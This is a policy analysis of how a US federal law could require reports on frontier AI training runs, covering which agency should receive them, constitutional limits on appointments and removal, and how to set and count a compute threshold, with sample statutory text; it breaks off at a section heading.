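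CISA has the right kind of legal experience because it's building a mandatory reporting system, but its record on the 2022 act is discouraging and it lost around 30 percent of its staff in a year. In January 2024, intruders also got into the online tool that chemical plants had used to send CISA their security plans. Hackers have breached other agencies too, including the nuclear weapons agency in July 2025, through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Whichever agency gets the reports should quickly replace the default of a letter or email with a secure channel and hold no more detail than it needs.

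The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no violation, and it used that power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. It also has many litigators, but some of the likely filers are its opponents in antitrust cases, and national security is outside its normal work.

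The choice of agency is still open, as two other Senate bills show. S. 4656, from 2026, would send notices of certain incidents involving frontier models to the Defense Department, which makes much more sense for models the military uses than for others. S. 5616, introduced in late 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. A new office would have a clear purpose and no competing mission, but it would start without security clearances, computer systems or anyone to notice late reports.

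### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

CAISI has the most relevant technical skill in Commerce, but its short history shows how vulnerable an office is when no statute establishes it. The Biden administration announced it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it in NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to their new models before and after release so it could test them for dangerous capabilities.

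The order had not created the institute, so Trump's revocation did not end it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave the center a new task, protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The center kept its voluntary agreements and continued testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

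The government's main AI testing body fared better than the reporting requirement, but a Secretary changed its name and mission with a press statement and could have closed it the same way.

Rep. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would fix that by writing the center into law, so a later Secretary would need Congress to agree to abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An earlier text gave Commerce 60 days after enactment to establish the center (House Science Committee, 2026), and the substitute gave the Secretary three months to appoint a director with relevant experience (House Science Committee, 2026).

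The disputed part of the bill was its funding. The bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overhead, $20 million would pay for 80 people and leave nothing for computing time. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Neither amendment would have given the center power to demand a report.

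A statute would not stop a Secretary from shrinking the staff, either. Congress created the Education Department in 1979, and it still cut its workforce roughly in half in 2025. The Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead while the lawsuits continued. Codifying CAISI would make it harder to close, but a determined administration could still cut nearly all of its staff.

### The Under Secretary and the Office of AI Security

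The June 2026 draft of Obernolte and Trahan's larger package relied on CAISI. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists the center in the opening subtitle on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced seven weeks later, gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

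The bill's only description of that official is a line in the definitions: the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, contrasts this line with the workload. Besides the three sets of regulations and the two reporting channels, the Under Secretary would have to license the independent assessors, review the coverage thresholds and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The bill has no section establishing an office, authorizes no money and gives no special hiring power. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

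The criticism is fair, and the bill's fee provision also supports it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to charge large frontier developers enough to cover the cost of registration, which is one of the smallest jobs on the list. Those fees could not pay for reading incident reports or licensing assessors. According to the post, CAISI probably wouldn't be much better off, because Chris Fall and another senior figure had just left it.

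According to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Rep. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow. The revision replaces the Under Secretary with an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary.

The new arrangement is stronger, even though an assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary. A statutory office can have its own staff and budget line. Senators can ask a nominee at a public confirmation hearing whether the reports will be read, and the need for confirmation stops a Secretary from quietly appointing someone friendly to the industry. Under the July text, the Secretary could replace the Under Secretary immediately.

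Requiring Senate confirmation can also leave a post empty. After Jen Easterly left on January 20, 2025, CISA had no Senate-confirmed director for the rest of the year. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets an acting official fill such a post temporarily, normally for 210 days if nobody is nominated. After that, the head of the department takes over the duties that the law reserves for the post. A statute should therefore require the Secretary to do the office's work when nobody else can, so that reports are still read during a vacancy.

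### Who may issue binding rules

The choice between the two versions also affects whether the agency's rules would survive a lawsuit. Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, only an "officer" of the United States may exercise significant federal authority, and in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court treated writing regulations as such authority. An ordinary civil servant can therefore draft a regulation, but an officer has to issue it. The president must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation.

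The Constitution allows the Commerce Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer, meaning that a Senate-confirmed superior directs and supervises their work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that no such superior could review patent judges' final decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the Health Secretary's appointment of a health task force's members because the Secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

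The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether the Secretary can review all of the Under Secretary's decisions. The Secretary could probably fire the Under Secretary, since the power to appoint usually includes the power to remove. For emergency orders, the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Secretary final authority, even without the Under Secretary's agreement. For regulations and licenses, it names only the Under Secretary, so a developer challenging a rule could argue that Congress deliberately chose not to give the Secretary the final say. A court would probably assume that the Secretary supervises an official in the same department, but if it disagreed, the rules on safety frameworks and the assessors' licenses could all be struck down.

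Congress could end that argument by adding a sentence to the law that lets the Secretary review and reverse any rule. Requiring Senate confirmation would also end it, because confirmation satisfies the Appointments Clause whether the official is a principal or an inferior officer.

The CAISI bill has a similar weak point because it has the Secretary appoint the director "acting through the Under Secretary" who runs NIST. An under secretary is not the head of a department, so if Congress later gave the center power to issue rules, a challenger would ask whether the Secretary had personally approved the appointment. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost *Lucia v. SEC* in 2018 because its staff, rather than the commissioners, had chosen its in-house judges. This is not a problem while CAISI only tests models. For a short reporting law, the safest course is to give the rulemaking power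 to the Secretary of Commerce, a principal officer, and let others draft the rules.

Even if a court threw out every regulation the office had issued, a self-executing reporting duty would still bind companies.

### Whether an independent commission would help

For most of a century, Congress shielded agencies from White House control by putting several commissioners in charge, giving them fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for cause. The Supreme Court ended this option for regulators on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

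The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump gave none of those reasons. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must be able to remove at will the officials who use it.

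A reporting agency would fall under that reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the activities that the Court counted as executive: issuing regulations about private conduct, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name. Enforcing a reporting requirement for training runs would involve at least one of these. Roberts named the Commerce Department among the bodies that Congress could take over if the Court accepted Slaughter's argument.

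The Federal Reserve kept its protection from removal in a separate decision the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, because of its distinct history. An AI commission has no comparable history. The Court left open how its ruling applies to inferior officers, but protecting a lower-ranking official from removal would probably accomplish little. The president could still order the Secretary to act, and could replace a Secretary who refused.

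Three justices dissented. Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text never mentions removal and that the history is far more mixed than the majority acknowledged. Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, argued that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. To take that power back now, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A drafter writing in 2027 knows this in advance and can limit the agency's discretion.

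Congress can still set a commission's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. These rules help if the statute itself requires companies to report, because a commission without a quorum can't grant exemptions or raise the reporting threshold. But if companies owe nothing until the commission issues a rule, a president can stop the program by leaving too few members for a quorum. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members left, one short of its quorum, and could not decide cases for most of the year.

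That advantage is real but narrow, and Congress can get it with fewer drawbacks by leaving exemptions out of the statute and giving no one the power to add them.

*Buckley* suggests a more useful form of insulation. The Court cited it in *Slaughter* for the point that not every office Congress creates has executive power. In *Buckley*, decided in 1976, congressional leaders had chosen most of the voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that a body appointed that way could gather and publish information but could not write rules or bring enforcement suits. Congress could therefore require companies to send a copy of each report to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor. The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can begin a removal. GAO could not punish a company that failed to file,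 but it could tell Congress about the failure, and it would still have the reports if a Secretary stopped reading them. The FRONTIER Act already gives GAO a related job, a yearly study of the market for independent assessors. The main drawback of the extra copy is that spies would have one more set of files to steal.

### One agency or two

The first reason to divide the work is that companies may be less open with an office that can fine them, and CAISI's testers depend on companies letting them in voluntarily. The best-known precedent is in aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for pilots to report near-misses and their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take their licenses, so NASA began running the program in 1976 and still does. Accidents are also investigated outside the FAA. The National Transportation Safety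 Board finds the causes and makes recommendations, and the FAA writes the rules.

The aviation precedent fits training-run reports less well than some other kinds of report. Near-miss reports are voluntary, and they are useful only if pilots are candid. Training-run reports are mandatory, and an investigator can check the dates, addresses and operation counts in them against logs. Candor matters more for safety-test results and for incidents that a company could plausibly call minor.

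Dividing the work has practical drawbacks. An office that spots a suspicious figure has to persuade another office to ask about it, and each may assume that the other is following up. Confidential information is held in two places, and a hostile Congress or president can stop the system from working by disabling either office. It is also harder to tell who is responsible. For instance, Treasury shares the lead on the voluntary testing framework under Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which Treasury office would do the work. Two full bureaucracies would also be far more than 520 reports a year require.

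Putting everything in one place can also discourage developers from reporting, and the FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would receive the incident reports and also advise the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes that power as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer unsure whether an incident is serious enough to report would know that the official reading the report advises the one who could suspend its main product. Most developers would still report a major incident, since hiding one is dangerous, but they would probably read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

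For training runs and clusters, the better arrangement is one office with legal power and a technical office that sees everything it receives. Both can sit in Commerce, which avoids a negotiation between departments each time someone wants a file. The following subsection would fit the sample statute:

> (h) ADMINISTRATION. (1) The Secretary shall carry out this section through the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, and shall give the Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a copy of each report within two business days after receiving it.
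>
> (2) A person that files a report under this section shall send a copy to the Comptroller General on the same day.
>
> (3) If an office named in paragraph (1) is vacant or no longer exists, the Secretary shall perform its duties under this section.
>
> (4) Only the Secretary may issue a regulation under this section.

Companies send a copy directly to the Comptroller General because a Secretary who wanted to bury the reports could fail to forward them. Paragraph (3) applies even if H.R. 9363 never passes and a later Secretary closes CAISI. BIS would handle investigations, and CAISI's staff would check the arithmetic and suggest follow-up questions, which BIS would send under its own authority. CAISI could then truthfully tell the companies whose models it tests that it has no power to fine them.

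## Setting the compute threshold and deciding who may change it

The sample reporting duty applies to training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a placeholder taken from Biden's 2023 order. Congress would have to choose its own threshold, tell companies how to count operations, and decide who may change the threshold later. The counting rule matters as much as the number, because two sensible ways of counting can give totals that differ tenfold for the same model.

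### What counts toward the total

The trillion-weight model described earlier needed about 10^26 operations to train on 17 trillion word-pieces. Suppose its developer has it write another 17 trillion word-pieces, then trains a second model, a tenth the size, on that text. Engineers call the text synthetic data and the procedure distillation. Writing takes only about two operations per weight for each word-piece, because there is no error to correct.

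| What the company counts for the smaller model | Operations |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Its own training and the writing of its training data | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and the training of the larger model | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The smaller model passes 10^26 only under the last rule, although it may be nearly as capable as the larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it was trained to imitate, for 3 percent of the training cost.

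The EU counts more than pre-training (the original run) toward its compute threshold. Developers must also include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, adds that the count for a distilled model includes the operations of the model it came from. The same applies to a quantized model, a copy with its weights rounded to save memory.

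The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and the developer adjusts its weights toward the attempts that scored well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover that computation, but a statute should include it explicitly, since a company could argue that only adjusting the weights is training.

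The bill doesn't mention synthetic data or specify whether a distilled model, which usually starts from fresh weights, counts as a modification of its teacher. The company in the example would be a frontier developer because of its larger model, but it could plausibly claim that it didn't have to publish a report on the smaller one.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but legislators dropped them from the final version. CSIS suggests that the legislators saw the weakness of naming one technique, since a developer might produce a small, powerful model some other way. Counting the operations that generate training data avoids part of that problem because the count applies whatever the technique is called.

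Counting too many operations also causes problems. If someone downloads an open model trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it over a weekend, the resulting model's total is above 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves it unclear whether that person "has trained" a frontier model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training operations. A similar rule would help with training-run reports, because developers adjust their models constantly. Without a minimum amount of new training, every adjustment to a model already above the threshold could require another report.

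### Measuring the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate operations from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method multiplies weights by word-pieces, as in the example above. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved.

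A company can easily understate the share of maximum speed that its chips achieved. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second that runs for 33 days could perform at most 2.85 × 10^26 operations. If the company assumes that its chips achieved 36 percent of their maximum speed, the run used 1.03 × 10^26 operations and the company must report it. At 34 percent, the run used 0.97 × 10^26 operations and the company does not have to report it. A law can discourage understatement, and give companies a reason to keep logs, by requiring any company without good records to assume that its chips ran at full speed the whole time.

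A statute should also write out its units, using "operations" for training runs and "operations per second" for clusters, because the abbreviations FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. CSIS and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both describe training thresholds in operations per second, which measures speed, but a training threshold is a total number of operations.

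### Why the right number changes

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. If the number needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four.

Threefold is at the cautious end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, collects three similar ones. Epoch AI found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition, they put algorithmic progress at around threefold. Their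 data are prices for running finished models, so their estimate measures training only indirectly.

Epoch AI's newer best guess for algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year, including training done after the original run, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates a much faster rate by looking at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

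| Yearly fall in operations needed | Where the rate comes from | To match a 10^26 model after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^18 |

The bottom right figure is implausibly low. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in a little over two hours, so the fastest rate can't last four years. Epoch AI is also wary of long extrapolations. It points out that a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

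Small developers may also not get all of the measured gain. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times fewer operations than an older one at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times fewer at 3 × 10^16. If improvements help mainly in large runs, a developer working at 10^24 would gain less than the average rate suggests. Distillation, however, helps small developers most. The two-year column is the safer basis for planning, and even its slowest rate cuts the requirement by three-quarters.

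The largest runs are also getting bigger. The number of operations used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. After two years at that pace, the largest run is 25 times bigger, and many more companies have passed any fixed threshold.

Forecasts of how many models will pass a given threshold vary widely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and 235 for 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. Epoch AI left out obscure or secret models and counted a model and its later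 fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that counts each version separately would cover more.

Public data can't show whether these forecasts are on track. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's database listed only three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That is far fewer than the forecasts implied, but developers don't have to publish their totals. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI has had to look for ones that score as high on benchmarks as models already known to exceed that level. With training-run reports, the government could count the models directly.

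### A fixed number in the statute

California's SB 53 uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. A state agency must regularly recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI's director make similar recommendations every year from 2028, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws.

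A fixed number suits a law built to survive neglect because it works without any agency action. A company can read the statute and know whether it is covered, and no agency can raise the number to please the industry. But the number goes out of date in two ways. It covers more and more runs as runs get bigger, and the models it misses become more capable as training to a given level of capability takes fewer operations. Congress could correct the number, but it could easily ignore a recommendation to do so.

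### A number tied to a formula

Congress could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every run at least a tenth as large. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. An agency could plan its staffing around the steadier number.

Federal law already indexes one reporting duty this way, the requirement that companies notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In 2000 Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million and required yearly adjustments for changes in gross national product, which had brought it to $126.4 million by 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to indexing a threshold measured in operations. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations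 but exempted models less powerful than the best openly published one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

Unlike gross national product, which is public and which no single company can change much, the size of the largest training run is a trade secret that one company can change by itself. If a laboratory finished a run of 10^28 operations, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 10^27, and a competitor planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would no longer have to report, although its model would be no less dangerous. Publishing the new threshold would also reveal the size of the leader's run. More seriously, the formula keeps the number of reports steady without accounting for what smaller models can do.

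### Power to raise the number but not lower it

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "by regulation increase" the 10^26 threshold, as well as the revenue and spending figures that define the higher tiers. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the figures, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise after that, so a company must still file any report it already owes.

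There is a fair argument for this design. Companies that fall below the threshold when the law passes know that only Congress can bring them in. Models above 10^26 may also turn out to be harmless, as CSIS notes, and an agency should then be able to stop spending time on them. That matters most for the bill's expensive duties, such as yearly outside audits.

The problem is the standard the Under Secretary must apply. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires each threshold to be set at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in training costs, inflation, and the effect on companies subject to the heavier duties.

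Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures, but gains in algorithmic efficiency are usually a reason to lower the operations figure, which the Under Secretary has no power to do. Suppose the bill became law in March 2027 and the first review took place two years later. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could by then match a 2027 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.1 × 10^25. If the 2027 model was dangerous enough to cover, the standard would support a threshold near 10^25, but the Under Secretary could only keep the existing number or raise it. The required review doesn't cover whether a lower number would be better.

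Section 3(f) also sets no maximum. An Under Secretary who raised the figure to 10^29 would release every developer below it from nearly every duty in the bill. A challenger could argue that such a rule failed the "best calculated" standard. The Under Secretary would also need to go through notice and comment first, but the change could still happen within a year or so.

Undoing an increase might be harder. A later Under Secretary who wanted 10^26 back would have to repeal the rule, and a developer could argue that the bill only grants power to raise the threshold. The developer might well lose, because an agency can normally repeal its own rules, and repeal would bring back the number in the statute. But the bill doesn't settle the point, and an administration that wanted the lower threshold could spend years in court over it.

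Section 3(f) repeats the bill's cross-reference error, so the Under Secretary's power depends on the same faulty references as the definition of a frontier developer.

### Power to move the number both ways

The EU AI Act gives its regulator the most flexibility. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a binding change that the European Parliament or the member governments can block, normally within three months. The article sets no minimum or maximum for the threshold.

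Two other provisions make the threshold less rigid. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't that capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will, and can include its arguments in the notice. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model passed the threshold.

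In principle, this design handles efficiency best, because a regulator can adjust the threshold in either direction as the technology changes. So far the EU has been slow to use it. By July 2025, France and Germany had pressed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest coverage. In February 2026, the Commission's plans included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, tens of models were about to pass 10^25, but the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.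 The duties became enforceable on August 2, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Most of the pressure in that episode was to raise the threshold, and an American agency should expect the same. Companies above the threshold know the law covers them and can lobby for relief, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to ask for a lower threshold. A power to move it either way may therefore work like the FRONTIER Act's one-way power unless Congress limits how far the threshold can rise.

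New York's RAISE Act lets an agency write rules to implement the law. This power is weaker than the EU's, because the power to implement a statute doesn't ordinarily include the power to change a number in it. If Congress wants the threshold to be adjustable, it has to say so and name the official who may change it. Any such change would be a regulation, which Congress could cancel soon after it came out.

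### A number combined with a money test

Some laws and bills add a revenue or spending test to the operations count. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its computing cost at least $100 million. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply their heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but their basic duties have no revenue test. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 doesn't count operations. It covers a developer that spent over $5 million in computing on one model and over $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months. These thresholds seem aimed at cheap but capable models such as China's DeepSeek-R1.

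A revenue test spares universities and small companies, and it makes a bill easier to pass. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything. The June draft of the Great American AI Act required more than $50 million in revenue even for its lowest tier. The FRONTIER Act dropped that test.

A problem with spending tests is that the same computation gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's trend data show that performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $45 million in two years. If a law requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million, more and more runs will meet the compute threshold without meeting the spending threshold.

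The test isn't worth the complication for a reporting duty. The 35-day run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would use 84 million chip-hours on 100,000 H100 chips, which would cost $168 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 operations would still cost about $17 million. A company that can pay either sum can afford to file an opening and a closing report.

### Whether operations are a good enough measure of danger

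Critics say every version of the threshold measures the wrong thing. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that thresholds based on operations favor one way of building AI over others and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that better data, better model designs and other optimizations can make a model more capable without more training operations. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

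Critics are right that training compute is a flawed measure of what a model can do, and its defenders mostly agree. The European Commission's guidelines call training operations "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but use them because they combine a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that a developer can easily estimate. Tests of dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but they come too late for a report that is due before the run begins.

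How much the inaccuracy matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a law forbids a company to release a model without a license, wrongly covering a harmless model could delay a product for months. Under a reporting law, wrongly covering a harmless training run creates some paperwork. BIS estimated in 2024 that its detailed quarterly questions would take each company about 330 hours a year, and the sample statute asks for less. Even if nine out of ten reported runs produced harmless models, the government would still learn of the tenth in time to ask how the company was protecting it. *Intolerable Risk* similarly treats operation counts as most useful for picking out models that need a closer look.

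That reply deals only with the problem of covering too much. A reporting law that misses a dangerous run fails just as a licensing law would, because the government never learns of the run. The obvious remedy is a low threshold, which imposes little burden when the law requires only reports. If the high end of Kumar and Manning's forecast is right and 306 models pass 10^25 by the end of 2028, two reports on each would mean 612 filings over several years. Even a far lower threshold would produce a manageable number of filings. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025.

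Companies also have less reason to object to a 10^25 threshold than they would have had in 2023. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU already has to notify the Commission at that level, so it has to track the model's total training compute anyway.

Specialized models need separate treatment, because a general threshold low enough to include them would be impractical. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent and would not cover most of these models at any size, since it applies only to models with broad training data and general uses.

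A better objection to a low reporting threshold is that Congress might later attach heavier duties to it. Once the number is in law, Congress can reuse it in a licensing or liability bill with a single sentence. An AI company might accept reporting at 10^25 and still oppose the threshold for that reason. Congress can't bind its successors, but it can avoid encouraging this by confining the threshold to the reporting section and leaving terms such as "frontier developer" out of that section.

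Designating models by name, as the EU can, would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. But it doesn't suit a duty that has to apply without agency action, because a company can't report before a training run based on a designation that comes later. An early version of SB 53 was more cautious. It would have required California's attorney general to propose legislation, rather than cover smaller developers himself, if he concluded that they posed a catastrophic risk. For federal reports, BIS's existing survey power is a better fallback because it lets the government question a particular company below the threshold while the Defense Production Act remains in force.

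### A threshold clause for the sample statute

The most durable combination is a number that changes on a date in the statute, with limited power for the Secretary of Commerce to depart from it:

> (i) THRESHOLD. (1) The threshold is 10^26 operations until two years after the enactment of this Act, and 10^25 operations after that. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold is always 10^23 operations.
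>
> (2) The Secretary may by regulation replace the general threshold in paragraph (1) with any number from 10^24 to 10^27. The regulation shall apply only to training runs that begin at least 180 days after it is published, and shall lapse three years after publication.
>
> (3) A person shall count the operations used in original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including those that produce the model's attempts at tasks. A person shall also count the operations that it, its affiliates or its contractors use to generate training data. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A person without adequate records shall assume that each chip ran at its maximum speed.
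>
> (4) After a person files a closing report on a model, further training of that model, or training of another model mainly on its outputs, is a covered training run only if the operations added since that report exceed one-third of the threshold.
>
> (5) Every two years, the Comptroller General shall publish an estimate of how many operations are needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations on the date of enactment, and shall recommend to Congress whether to raise or lower the threshold.

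The threshold's fall to 10^25 after two years is based on efficiency tripling each year, the more cautious of the central estimates. It happens even if the Commerce Department does nothing. Companies that dislike it have a reason to ask the Secretary for a rule, so the burden of getting the agency to act falls on those best able to do it.

The range in paragraph (2) limits the damage from a Secretary who wants the reports to stop. The largest runs are growing fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so a maximum of 10^27 would not exempt the leading companies for long. A rule that raised the threshold would also lapse without the next Secretary having to repeal it. At the bottom of the range, a run of 10^24 operations would cost around $1.7 million at the same rent as before. Many startups could afford that, and Congress should decide whether to cover smaller runs.

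Under paragraph (4), a developer would have to report the distilled model in the earlier example, because generating its training data and training it took 4.4 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of 10^26. A weekend of fine-tuning would not require a report. The paragraph applies only to a developer's own models, so a company that starts from someone else's open model counts just the operations it adds.

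The definition of a covered training run in subsection (g) would then refer to "the threshold" instead of 10^26. The customer list in the cluster report should keep the 10^26 cutoff. At 10^25, it would include any customer that rented about 630 H100 chips for six months, and most of those customers would be running finished models. The cluster threshold can also stay at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster a tenth as fast could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 35 days without appearing in any cluster report, but the developer would still have to report the run.

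## Wording the agency's rulemaking power so that courts uphold it

The sample statute works without regulations, but the Commerce Department should still have the power to write some. Engineers will invent training methods that Congress didn't foresee, and some companies will report as little as the wording allows. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a cursory one and that the law gives the state no realistic way to demand more. Illinois's law on audits of AI developers also lacks explicit rulemaking power, and he expects auditors there to compete to give their clients the least trouble.

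A company can challenge a regulation in court. Judges normally try to decide such a case on the wording of the statute before they consider the Constitution, so the company will start by arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue the regulation.

### When the statute is unclear

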